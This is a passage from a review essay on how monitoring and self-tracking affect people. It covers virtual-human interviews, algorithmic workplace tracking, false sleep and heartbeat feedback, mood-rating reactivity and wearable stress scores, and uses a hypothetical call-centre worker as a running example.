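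Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who thought a person was operating the virtual human (16.5 against 18.6). They also reported less effort to make a good impression (d = 0.37). Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 for the fear measure, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.4. Whether a person or a computer was actually operating the virtual human made no difference to either result. The analysis covered only 154 people, partly because the researchers dropped those who did not believe what they had heard about the operator, which can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

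Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, reports that participants' faces also showed more intense sadness when they thought no human was observing. The interview included questions such as "What's something you feel guilty about?" One participant who believed the interview was automated called it "way better than talking to a person".

The virtual human belonged to a system designed to identify signs of depression from nonverbal behaviour, so the participants were relaxing in front of something built to model their mental state. A researcher also analysed the videos later. The introduction that Gratch and colleagues reproduce promised anonymity and mentioned speech recognition and equations for choosing replies, but not signs of depression. The participants may have been at ease partly because they did not think of the interview as a way to draw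 inferences about them. This experiment does not show whether they would have confided as much after a fuller explanation.

A machine may lose some of this advantage as it becomes more like a person. MedPath's *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* summarises a University of Auckland trial in which people gave their most socially desirable answers about loneliness to a digital human, less desirable ones to a text chatbot, and the least desirable to an online questionnaire. Time may also matter. Gratch and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients described themselves more flatteringly to a virtual human over repeated sessions, but less flatteringly to a text-based system.

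*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments, with 3,499 participants, on how people respond to being tracked, including at work. In one of them, 215 business students compared two job offers with the same pay. Both employers tracked social interactions with a badge, but one used an algorithm to analyse the data and the other used a human analyst. The students preferred the company with the algorithm (d = 0.54), where they expected to worry less about what others thought of them (d = 0.54) and to have more autonomy (d = 0.45). In another experiment, 117 undergraduates chose how an app would track them during a test, and 79 per cent picked the algorithm over the analyst.

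People who would rather be monitored by a machine than by a person may still be unhappy with the machine. In an experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, 82 per cent of people who read about a job without monitoring liked the situation, compared with 47 per cent when an algorithm did the tracking and about 41 per cent when a person did. Another 1,003 people imagined working in an airline's call centre that offered staff an optional smartwatch. Those whose data would go to an algorithm expected to feel only slightly less judged than those whose data would go to a person, averaging 5.3 rather than 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

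### Why the results conflict

Raveendhran and Fast found that people expect more autonomy under an algorithm, while Schlund and Zitek found that people feel less. Different questionnaires are unlikely to explain the conflict, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy questions from Raveendhran and Fast's.

The purpose of the monitoring explains only part of these results. The virtual interviewer did not grade people, so they had nothing to lose by looking sad. In the imagined sales job, the algorithm's disadvantage appeared only when it was used for evaluation. But Raveendhran and Fast told some of 1,101 employed adults that their company would use the badge data only to help them develop, and told others that it would use the data for personnel decisions. People accepted the developmental use more readily, yet they preferred the algorithm to a human analyst by about the same margin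 in both cases.

People's reactions may depend more on whether the machine only records and analyses or also delivers the verdict. In the badge experiment, the algorithm analysed the data and the company made the decisions. In Schlund and Zitek's video calls, the AI itself appeared to tell the students that they were doing badly. A person who is only being recorded would rather have no human watching, but if she is going to be judged, she may want it done by someone who can take her circumstances into account. Raveendhran and Fast themselves note that people who accept tracking by technology may still object to technology that makes personnel decisions on its own.

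Being able to explain oneself probably accounts for part of the difference. One student in Schlund and Zitek's research complained that people were just trying to think of ideas when the AI monitor "went off". A student could at least imagine explaining that to a research assistant. None of these experiments let participants contest an algorithm's judgment, so the idea that an appeal would restore their sense of autonomy is still a guess.

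The kind of information also matters. Thinking up theme park rides reveals nothing shameful, so a human observer does the participant little harm and may show some understanding. A listener that cannot despise anyone is valuable when people talk about guilt, because they expose much more of themselves. Mental-state modelling at work combines the less comfortable parts of both situations, because it scores private feelings. By this reasoning, Ruth's call software is particularly badly designed, because an algorithm seems to judge her, a person with power over her sees the result, and neither can tell her which part of the call lowered her score.

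This reconciliation fits the results, but it relies on comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A proper test would be a single experiment that separately varied who collects the data, who decides, what the person stands to lose and whether she can answer back.

### Beyond a single session

Most of these experiments compared a machine with a person, so they provide little evidence about whether being watched is itself harmful. One exception compared people watched by cameras with people who were unobserved. The British Psychological Society reports that the watched participants detected faces almost a second faster, while their anxiety did not change over the experiment. In Open Forum's *Surveillance state*, the researchers suggest that pervasive monitoring could still add unseen stress to daily life. Their anxiety measures do not support that idea, although a laboratory session may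 be too short for the stress to appear.

Many participants also only imagined the situation. Their answers show what people expect to feel, which matters when they choose a job, but people can be poor at predicting what they will get used to. Where the monitoring seemed real, it lasted minutes and didn't build up a record over time. Nobody received a second bad score after trying hard to improve on the first, or learned over months which tone of voice the software scored highly. The experiments therefore don't show whether a loss of two ideas in a five-minute task would vanish by the second week or recur on every call for a year.

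For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues installed video cameras with microphones in ten Finnish households and logged the use of computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months. According to the press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the surveillance caused all but one of them annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger. It did not cause problems as severe as depression. One household left the study after six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable.

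Logging what people did on their computers disturbed them as much as the cameras did, which surprised the researchers. Participants disliked the logging partly because it exposed their conversations. A system that models its user from typed messages may therefore feel as intrusive as one that watches her face.

Reactions levelled off after about three months, and Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. But they attribute this to changes in behaviour. Almost all the participants had found ways to control what the system recorded, by hiding activities from the sensors or moving them out of the house. Any unexpected social event could upset these new routines. People can therefore report a steady level of distress on a monthly questionnaire while still putting considerable effort into controlling what is recorded.

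The study had only twelve volunteers and no unmonitored households for comparison, so it cannot show how common these effects would be. The volunteers had answered an internet advertisement, so people who hate being watched probably never applied, and the effects on an average household could be worse. The data went to researchers with no power over anyone's pay, and the system did not try to infer how the participants felt.

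That last difference affects how far people could adapt to mental-state modelling in the same way. A camera covers only part of a room, so its owner can undress elsewhere. Ruth can delete a sentence before she sends it, but she cannot take a call without using her voice or hide her pulse from the watch while she wears it.

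## Experiments in which a device tells people how they feel

If Ruth has a tense afternoon after her watch shows a score of 68, the score may have made her tense, or the watch may have correctly detected that she already was. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers show people false readings or present the same kind of data under different names. If people's feelings still follow the reading, the reading must have influenced them.

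### One signal, two names

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, first surveyed 188 people about devices that collect personal data automatically. According to Hollis's dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (2018), respondents chose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and gave a main reason for wanting each. Those who chose calories burned or use of time mostly wanted to reach a goal or improve, while those who chose stress or mood mainly wanted to understand themselves. Many respondents expected such a system to measure their emotions objectively. But someone who wears a sensor because she is unsure how she feels can check its readings only against those same uncertain feelings, whereas a runner who doubts the distance on her watch can check the route on a map.

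In the experiment that followed, 64 participants used a system that measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. The system presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. These labels had a statistically significant effect on how participants judged their own emotions, though the effect may have been small.

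Participants had ways of testing the system but deferred to it. Some overrode their own sense of how they felt because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. An obvious test would not have helped them much. A wearer who thought of something upsetting and saw the line rise might rightly conclude that the sensor works, but the line would also have risen if she had thought of something exciting. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025), a paper on Fitbit's stress detection, acknowledges that positive experiences produce bodily changes similar to those of stress.

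Both labels were therefore plausible names for the same signal, and participants may have used them to decide what they felt when they were unsure. That would be milder deference than giving up a clear feeling because a machine disagrees. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, people who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but a reading that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. Some felt better after a more positive reading, while a few felt that it dismissed their distress.

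The labels also help to interpret the experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, which did not establish whether a heart-rate display makes people more aware of their bodies or whether they simply trust it over their own experience. Van Dijk and colleagues proposed testing this with false heart rates. Hollis and colleagues ran a different test, but their result supports the second explanation, since changing the label alone shifted people's judgements. In van Dijk's experiment, the display's influence also lasted to the end of the session. When participants rated all the tasks again, up to about 25 minutes later, the ratings of those who had seen their heart rate still matched it more closely, although they did not remember their earlier stress measurably better than the others did.

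Explaining how a system works does not reliably make people more sceptical of it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that an explanation of a working emotion detector made some users think it was more accurate and others less accurate.

People who examine a label they dispute can also end up either rejecting or accepting it. In *Speejis* (2025), a study of software that adds emotion cues to voice messages, two participants disagreed with the results, so the researchers played the recordings back to them. One realised that their voice fell at the end of sentences, which explained why the software had labelled it sad, but insisted that they were not sad. The other was surprised to find that the label matched what they had meant. Both could check the label against a recording, whereas Ruth has nothing comparable for her pulse at lunch.

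### False sleep scores

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that supposedly measured how well they had slept. When participants got up the next day, the watch showed a good or bad result that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated their symptoms before seeing the result, at noon, at three o'clock, and in the laboratory that evening.

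By the evening, people given the bad result felt less alert (d = 0.79) and sleepier and more tired (d = 0.55) than those given the good one. An effect of 0.79 means nearly four in five people with the good result felt more alert than the average person with the bad one. *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) had earlier tested the same idea with only 22 people.

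Participants given a false result indicating poor sleep felt duller but did not perform noticeably worse. The groups differed by only 0.12 on a test of basic vigilance and by 0.20 on a test of how strongly sleep-related cues drew their attention. Neither difference was significant, although a study of this size could miss a modest effect. Everyone received either a good or a bad result, so the evening difference could also reflect harm from the bad result, benefit from the good one, or both.

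Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, recruited 54 healthy sleepers and told them that an algorithm would turn their sleep diaries into a personal score. After a week, some received an email congratulating them on a score of 92 out of 100, shown in green with a smiling face. Others received an apology and a score of 22, shown in red with an unhappy face. Over the following week, the two groups did not differ reliably in how much their minds raced before sleep, how they slept, or how anxious they felt. Anxiety fell slightly in the group with the bad score.

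Robson and colleagues did not measure daytime alertness, where the earlier effect appeared, so their result is not a failed replication. Their participants also saw a single score that did not come from a sensor, and they had no sleep problem for it to confirm. A score probably has more influence on people who already worry about what it measures. That would fit van Dijk's experiment, in which a supposed stress level troubled mainly the participants who feared bodily signs of anxiety.

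### False heartbeats

Other devices give a false reading without words or numbers. Jean Costa and colleagues built EmotionCheck (2016), a wristband that responds to a rising heart rate by tapping the wrist slightly slower than the heart is beating. Costa told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Cornell researchers create mental health personal aid*, 2018) that wearers who are not thinking about the taps feel as if they are their own pulse. They then seem to conclude, without noticing, that they are fairly calm.

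A later version, BoostMeUp, gave the clearest result. Costa reports that 72 people took maths tests under pressure while a device tapped their wrists. Slow tapping lowered their anxiety, improved their scores and increased the variability of their heartbeat, a sign of lower stress. Fast tapping had the opposite effects. Participants may have reported less anxiety out of politeness to the experimenter, but politeness would not easily explain better maths scores. Unlike the sleep watch, this device changed performance, perhaps because people felt the signal during the test instead of reading a score hours earlier.

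PsyPost describes an experiment in which 50 people prepared a speech while wearing a wristband called Doppel, which they believed would monitor their blood pressure. For half of them, it vibrated more slowly than their resting heart rate, and their anxiety rose less than that of the others, whose wristbands were off. The vibration may have helped because people mistook it for their pulse, but any gentle rhythm might have had the same effect.

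*Wearables in ADHD*, a review, describes a trial in which 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder wore Doppel for eight weeks, with vibrations that were either linked to their heart rate or set in fixed patterns. Anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups. The improvement may have come from the rhythm, from participants' hope that the device would help, or from the passage of time. Tapping speed mattered in Costa's single session, but there is little evidence so far that a false heartbeat keeps calming people for weeks.

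Feeling their real heartbeat may calm people too. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) showed frightening and funny film clips to 30 people who felt their real heartbeat, a sham heartbeat or nothing on the wrist. The real heartbeat appeared to make the frightening clips less disturbing, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If people took on whatever the device suggested, a racing pulse should have frightened them more. The result is weak, but it is consistent with van Dijk's other explanation, that feedback can make people more aware of their bodies.

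### How a wrong reading can come true

False readings also occur outside laboratories. A 2026 pilot study, *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, found very little correlation between how stressful people thought something was and how their bodies responded. Errors can also be biased in one direction. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), software classified the neutral or serious faces of calm, satisfied people as negative.

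If a wrong reading changes how the user feels, it can start a loop. The user's feeling moves towards the reading, the sensor picks up the change, and the next reading seems to confirm the first. Suppose Ruth's real stress at noon is 40 on her watch's scale, but strong coffee adds 28 points, so the watch shows 68. Ruth half believes it, and her stress moves halfway to that score. Each hour, half of the coffee's remaining effect wears off, and nothing else affects her stress.

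| | Noon | One o'clock | Two o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's stress before she looks | 40 | 54 | 61 |
| Points added by the coffee | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| Score on the watch | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Ruth's stress after she looks | 54 | 61 | 64.5 |
| Score if she had never looked | 68 | 54 | 47 |

Ruth's score stays at 68 because she looks at it, and her feelings rise to match it. By the evening the coffee has worn off, but she feels very nearly a 68, so the watch's score is accurate. If she had never looked, the score would have dropped as the coffee wore off.

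The watch also appears more accurate than it is. If a developer asks Ruth how she feels just after she looks at it, the noon score is 14 points out, instead of the 28 it would have been had she not looked. The error also halves at one and two o'clock, although the sensor has not improved. Ruth remembers three identical scores and a tense afternoon, so she has good reason to trust the watch more next time. If that trust makes her move further towards each score, the loop becomes stronger.

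The size of the effect depends on the invented figures. If Ruth moved only a quarter of the way each time, she would settle at 54. If she were sure that she felt fine, she might not move at all, and the score would fall as it should. A low score could also start a loop that calms her.

There is evidence for separate links in the loop, but these experiments did not follow the whole loop. Labels and false scores changed what people said they felt, and false heartbeats changed the variability of people's real heartbeats. It is less clear that a number on a screen affects the body in the same way. Average stress did not rise in van Dijk's experiment, which counts against a loop that escalates quickly. However, half of the tasks were relaxing, so participants also saw reassuring readings, and all the readings were true.

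When the Fitbit Sense 2 detects a stress response, it invites wearers to reflect on how they feel and log their mood. They can choose positive or negative moods, so they are free to disagree with the alert. But a mood logged after an alert is not independent evidence that the alert was right. A developer who used these logs to check the alerts' accuracy would be partly measuring the alerts' influence. Asking wearers how they feel before showing them the reading would avoid this problem.

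This feedback could be stronger with a language model, because the user can repeat the label in her next message. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she sounds overwhelmed and she replies that being overwhelmed is exhausting, the system may treat her reply as new evidence, even though she was repeating its word. Research on generative AI offers only indirect support. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), participants saw AI-generated images based on their personal data. Images that seemed accurate often made people treat the depicted feelings as more real and settled. Twelve participants said that images that seemed not to match their data encouraged them to see their experiences differently, so a visible mistake may do less harm than a plausible one.

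An emotion label can also affect people's thinking without making them feel worse. In *Feeling and Thinking While Reading*, 60 students read scientific texts online, and half received feedback on their emotions from facial recognition software. The students who received feedback did no better on a multiple-choice test than the others, but they elaborated more in their writing.

### Calming people, with or without their knowledge

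Although false readings can make people feel worse, some readings, including true ones, can make them feel better. Among van Dijk's participants who saw no feedback, those who thought of themselves as easily upset reported more stress than the rest. This difference disappeared among those who saw their heart rate. The researchers suggest that people who expected to be stressed found the display reassuring.

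*Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot trial with autistic children, tested a device that showed them signs of their anxiety. Children who used it were more likely to begin a calming strategy during stressful tasks, and their heart rate rose less. Their breathing did not differ measurably, so it is uncertain what calmed them. Deferring to the device may be sensible for a child who has trouble noticing anxiety until it is severe.

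Deception is harder to justify. Costa saw it as an advantage that wearers could concentrate on something else while the technology acted on them "in the back of their mind". His colleague Tanzeem Choudhury pointed out that people struggling with mental illness are often not proactive, so a device that requires little effort could reach those who would never start a breathing exercise. But the same feature makes the device manipulative, because its false pulse works by giving wearers a mistaken belief about their own bodies rather than an exercise they can accept or refuse.

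Consent would answer much of this objection. Someone who buys a wristband knowing that it imitates a slow heartbeat has chosen the illusion, much as people choose to watch a frightening film. But the illusion may not survive full disclosure, because Costa's account depends on the wearer not thinking about the tapping. Consent also has to cover the purpose. Fast tapping made people more anxious, so whoever sets the speed can raise or lower the wearer's anxiety. A call centre that told a worker she was "alert and engaged" after six hours of complaints might keep her on the phone when she needed a break.

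*Don't go reading my emotions* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes how people can become alienated from their own emotions even when they feel better. It also warns that a dominant group may impose its emotional norms on others and treat their norms as deviant. Both concerns apply to the autistic children, who could learn from their device either to recognise their anxiety or to distrust any feeling that it does not confirm. Researchers could test which happens by taking the device away after a few months and checking whether the children notice their anxiety sooner than they did before using it.

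## Studies of people who track their own mood and body

If Ruth wakes up uneasy about her stress score at the weekend, when only her watch is scoring her, fear of her team leader is unlikely to be the reason. People who track themselves by choice are in a similar position, so studying them helps to separate the effects of paying attention to one's own state from the effects of worrying about who sees the data. Monitoring at work combines the two. The separation is imperfect because researchers nearly always see the data, and in some clinical trials a nurse does too.

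People who choose to track themselves probably mind it less than those who would refuse. This matters a great deal in studies that asked current owners how they liked their device, and less in studies that randomly assigned volunteers to track or not.

### Rating one's mood several times a day

Researchers use momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people to rate their feelings several times a day, so that people don't have to recall how they felt last week. But each prompt makes people examine their mood, and within a day or two they know what the next questions will be. If this attention changes how they feel, more prompts should have a larger effect.

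Researchers in Germany tested this by randomly assigning 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Mood showed no overall trend in either group. Emotional clarity (how easily students could tell what they were feeling) rose by only 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, and students given nine prompts gained no more than those given three. The researchers measured clarity by asking students how easy each mood rating was and how certain they were of it. Some of the rise may therefore reflect practice with the scale, which the experiment can't rule out because every student received prompts.

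Students who are bad at shaking off a low mood did not feel worse as the week went on. The researchers had also expected that they would, since the prompts would keep drawing their attention to their mood. But most participants were young women on a break between semesters, and a stressful term might have been a harder test.

Depressed patients may benefit more from tracking their mood. According to *Effect of self-monitoring through experience sampling on emotion differentiation in depression*, 55 patients who rated their emotions for six weeks improved more at telling specific emotions apart than 24 who did not.

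In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues prompted 151 students three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. The students' positive feelings declined over that time. In interviews afterwards, students said that taking part had made them more aware of their emotions, but their ratings of their own awareness had fallen during the study. Perhaps people who start to notice their feelings realise how much they usually miss, and rate themselves more strictly. The interviewees may also have described the effect they thought such a study should have.

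The students' answers may have changed more than their feelings did. They finished the questionnaires faster as the study went on, and their ratings varied less. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, 2026) describes similar changes in other studies. In one, 706 adults took 32 per cent less time to answer by the end of a week, and in another the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3 to 8 per cent. Bored participants may leave the slider near the middle, which would look like a loss of happiness because people usually rate their positive emotions above the middle (the average was 65 out of 100 in the experiment by De Vuyst and colleagues). But leaving the slider near the middle should also have raised the students' ratings of negative feelings, and those did not rise. A real decline in happiness is therefore possible, caused either by the prompts or by something else in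 the students' lives.

In *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life*, Franzen and Lenferink (2025) recruited 184 people who had lost someone three to six months earlier. They randomly assigned 90 to report their grief reactions five times a day for two weeks, while the others waited without prompts. Afterwards, the groups did not differ reliably in symptoms of prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress or depression, which is evidence against the idea that attention to distress generally makes it worse. However, a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and people who could not bear such questions presumably did not sign up.

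The participants with the most severe grief at the start were the most likely to improve markedly, and Franzen and Lenferink suggest that self-monitoring may benefit them. That seems premature, because people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between, and early grief often eases on its own.

van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, planned a more informative trial. One group of mildly depressed people would rate their mood for twelve weeks, a second would rate how energetic they felt, and a third would only fill in a depression questionnaire at the start, middle and end. The second group would help to show whether any effect came from attending to mood or simply from answering a question every day. It was not a perfect comparison,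 because low energy is itself a symptom of depression.

The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than d = 0.25 would not matter clinically. With an effect of that size, about 60 per cent of one group would be better off than the average member of the other, compared with 50 per cent if tracking did nothing. Setting a threshold beforehand allows researchers to conclude that an effect is too small to matter, rather than only that they failed to find one, but it requires many participants. With the planned 160, a simple comparison between two of the groups would be uncertain by nearly 0.4 in either direction, so even a result of exactly zero would not rule out an effect of 0.25. Adjusting for each person's starting score would narrow the range somewhat.

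The trial's results do not seem to have been published. In May 2025, nine years after the planned start, its entry in a Dutch register (Onderzoek met Mensen's *Is your mood influenced when you monitor your mood using your smartphone?*) still listed it as recruiting and included no findings.

### Why the first report looks worst

People tend to report more anxiety, stress or low mood the first time researchers ask than they do later. Shrout and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by randomly assigning participants in diary studies to different starting dates. Arslan, Reitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Routinely Randomize Potential Sources of Measurement Reactivity* that random starting dates rule out the obvious explanation, that people join a study when they feel particularly bad and then recover, because participants who start later have had just as long to recover as those who started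 earlier.

Suppose that two groups feel equally anxious throughout, at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that everyone's first report is 6 points too high. They would report the following:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that starts in week 1 | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Group that starts in week 2 | No report | 46 | 40 |

A researcher who studied only the first group would see anxiety scores fall by 6 points and might credit the diary, although nobody feels any better. The second group still reports 46 in week 2, so time alone did not lower the scores.

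Shrout and colleagues concluded that first reports are too high. The same figures would also appear if everyone started at 46 and one week of reporting actually calmed them. But a drop that comes at once and then stops fits their explanation better, because a real benefit would probably grow with practice.

This bias makes self-tracking look helpful in any study without a proper comparison group. It may explain why depressive symptoms fell in all three groups that De Vuyst and colleagues studied, including the students who rated only states such as thirst. It does not explain the decline in positive feelings that Eisele and colleagues found, because Shrout and colleagues saw the bias only in reports of negative states.

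Arslan and colleagues tested whether the bias comes from unfamiliar questions. In their online diary, 1,345 women answered for up to 70 days. Each day the software randomly chose which of six questions about loneliness, stress and other states to show, so one woman might first see the loneliness question on the first day and another on the fifth. If people exaggerate when a question is new to them, their first answer to it should have been high whichever day they gave it. First answers differed negligibly from later ones. The bias may therefore be smaller than Shrout and colleagues thought, or it may occur at the start of a study regardless of which questions are new. Stone cites later work on several thousand students that found a strong bias.

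The meaning of a question can also change as people answer it repeatedly. Stone describes an experiment in which people who kept answering an anxiety questionnaire came to need a stronger feeling before they would call it anxiety. Their scores could fall even if their feelings stayed the same. To distinguish this from a real drop in anxiety, researchers would need an objective measure of the feeling, which they lack for most feelings.

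These problems also affect software trained on volunteers' ratings. If a volunteer calls a racing pulse "very stressed" on Monday and "a bit stressed" a week later, the software receives two different labels for the same signal. An app that compares a user's current mood with her first week's ratings could also report an improvement that never happened.

### Patients who monitor their moods for months

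People with depression or bipolar disorder have more reason than students to watch their moods, because noticing an early warning sign may help them prevent a relapse. They may also suffer more if watching turns into rumination.

In an encouraging early trial, Kauer and colleagues (2012) asked adolescents and young adults with early signs of depression to record their mood, stress and ways of coping on a mobile phone, while a comparison group recorded only everyday activities. Those who tracked their mood became more aware of their emotions, and greater awareness was associated with less depression. The evidence for the second link is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the tracking but not the awareness, and young people may understand their feelings better because they are recovering. The participants also joined the study through their doctors, so they were probably more ready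 than most to work on their moods.

Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions in Depression*, combined eight randomised trials with 1,230 patients, most of whom monitored their moods for between four months and a year. Patients with bipolar disorder who monitored themselves had slightly milder symptoms of depression (by 0.08 standard deviations) and mania (0.16), but both differences could be due to chance. Patients with depression alone who monitored themselves did better by 0.25 standard deviations after a year, but this result comes from only two trials and is barely statistically significant.

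The review does not show that monitoring is harmless. In all eight trials, patients who monitored their moods also received other help, such as calls from a nurse, coaching or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, so no trial compared monitoring alone with no monitoring. If monitoring made patients slightly worse and the extra help made them slightly better, the trials would find little overall effect. Astill Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the extra help obscures the effect of monitoring, but they take the results as an initial sign that tracking does not affect mood much. That may be right for these programmes, but none of them prompted patients several times a day. Only one of the three depression trials reported adverse effects, and three of its patients found the monitoring stressful.

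The Danish MONARCA trials give some reason to suspect that self-monitoring can do harm. In the first, researchers gave smartphones to 78 patients with bipolar disorder. Half used theirs to record their mood, sleep, activity and other details every day, and a nurse contacted them if the data suggested that they were getting worse. The rest used theirs as ordinary phones. After six months, the researchers found no overall effect. But *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014) reports signs that the monitored patients had fewer manic symptoms and longer-lasting depressive ones than the others.

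The difference between mania and depression is plausible. A patient whose activity is climbing may not realise anything is wrong, so she can learn something useful from her record. A depressed patient already knows she feels low, and recording it every evening may only confirm it. The protocol for a later trial, *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, accordingly calls for attention to patients' tendency to ruminate and dwell on the negative.

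The evidence for prolonged depression is still thin because it comes from secondary analyses, and researchers who make enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. A second trial followed 129 patients for nine months and also found no significant effect. According to Astill Wright and colleagues, depressive symptoms tended to be worse in the monitored group in both trials, but not reliably. Two weak results in the same direction are more worrying than one, though these came from the same research group and nearly the same system.

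The first trial's patients were also unusually committed. They had to be willing to use the trial phone as their main phone and could not have severe symptoms at the start, according to *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability*. More than 93 per cent of the monitored patients reported on themselves daily. In an American trial of a different app, patients completed 78 per cent of their daily check-ins in the first week but only 47 per cent by the sixteenth week.

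A new trial may show whether the nurse's involvement affects how patients do. The German review *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications* reports that researchers are comparing an adapted MONARCA system with and without feedback to clinicians. If patients do worse without the feedback, monitoring may be safe only when someone is ready to help.

The feedback a patient receives may also matter. Hartmann, Wichers and colleagues (2015), in *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect*, cite their own earlier finding that depressive symptoms fell among patients who received feedback about the positive feelings in their daily lives. This would fit the idea that a record of good moments interrupts rumination. But *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules*, a trial with 161 depressed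 outpatients, found no added benefit from self-monitoring with feedback, although 86 per cent of those who completed it would recommend it to others. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that tracking works.

### Trackers on the wrist

Most research on wearables concerns exercise, but some of it isolates the effect of seeing a number about oneself. Ryan, Edney and Maher (2019), in *Anxious or empowered?*, describe an experiment by Etkin (2016) in which 91 students wore a pedometer for a day, some with the display obscured. Those who could see their step count walked more but enjoyed walking less. Both groups wore a pedometer, so the device alone cannot explain the difference. The same pattern appeared with colouring and reading.

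*Wellbeing in the Making* (Karapanos, Gouveia and colleagues, 2016) reports Etkin's explanation that counting draws attention away from the pleasure of an activity and towards its output, so that it feels more like work. Ruth could likewise find a hot bath less restful if she keeps checking whether it has lowered her score. But Etkin's students had not asked to count their steps, whereas people who buy a tracker usually want the numbers. A person who is pleased to reach 10,000 steps may gain more enjoyment than she loses.

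Tracker owners mostly sound content. Ryan and colleagues surveyed 200 current and 37 former owners in Australia about feelings such as motivation, guilt and anxiety. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher meant more positive, current owners averaged 4.0 for how they felt while wearing the tracker and 2.7 for how they felt without it. The lower score could mean that owners have come to depend on the device, or merely that they are frustrated when, say, a long walk isn't counted.

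The survey recruited people through Facebook groups and included few who had given up their trackers. Those few were less positive about wearing them (3.65), so a survey that reached more former owners would probably have produced a more negative result. A survey of mostly current owners can't support Ryan and colleagues' conclusion that wearables carry little risk of psychological harm.

They also cite Karapanos and colleagues' study of 133 owners, which found that trackers gave people a sense of autonomy and competence. But each owner was asked to describe an outstanding positive experience with the tracker, so the study was unlikely to find harm. It is more informative about how often owners looked at their data, which by their own estimates fell over time from an average of 3.8 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. One owner had decided that "numbers are just numbers". If seeing a score causes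 distress, the distress may fade for people who lose interest and continue for those who are worried enough to keep looking.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a study of Dutch police officers. In *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App*, de Vries, Delahaij and colleagues (2025) enrolled 95 officers, who spent five weeks without a tracker and then five weeks wearing a Garmin watch. Its app showed them a stress estimate, their sleep and a measure of their remaining energy. Compared with the first five weeks, 8 of 15 outcomes improved, including perceived stress (by 0.46 standard deviations), general wellbeing (0.40) and awareness of stress and its causes (0.30). These effects are small, but larger than most in the studies of mood ratings.

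The weeks without a tracker always came first, so a quieter period at work or enthusiasm for a new watch could explain some of the improvement. The upward bias in first reports probably does not, because it would have inflated the officers' stress at the beginning, made the weeks without a watch look better than they were, and so hidden part of the benefit.

The officers were volunteers, and de Vries and colleagues analysed only 79 of them. They excluded twelve who had worn their own trackers during the weeks when they had agreed not to, and four who dropped out or did not finish. The results therefore leave out the officers who could not do without a tracker and some who may have disliked it. The data went to servers the researchers controlled, and officers might have found the watch much less helpful if their superiors could have seen their stress scores.

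About half of the officers also answered daily questions about how they felt, received weekly reports and could attend peer support meetings. These additions brought no clear extra benefit. The officers who had them recovered better after work than those who had only the watch, but their sleep problems and their confidence in changing their habits improved less. The watch may have been enough for people who wanted to understand their stress, and reporting on it every evening may have been one more task.

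Interviews show that the same score can please one wearer and upset another. For *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026) interviewed 17 regular exercisers who wore a Whoop band or an Oura ring. These devices use heart rate variability to calculate how well the wearer has recovered. Many participants found the scores reassuring, because a good one confirmed that their habits were working and a bad one could justify a rest day. One said she knew when she was tired but would feel lost without the device to confirm it.

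Others took the score as a grade. One person who wore the ring wanted at least 80 out of 100 and said of anything lower, "I feel like I've failed." A man who wore the band said that a red score would make him think he must be ill, although he knew that the company used red for any recovery below average. Some people also felt guilty about wasting a good score by not training. One man had become so anxious about his morning score that he stopped looking at it first thing. He kept using the sensor, which suggests that seeing the score troubled him more than being measured.

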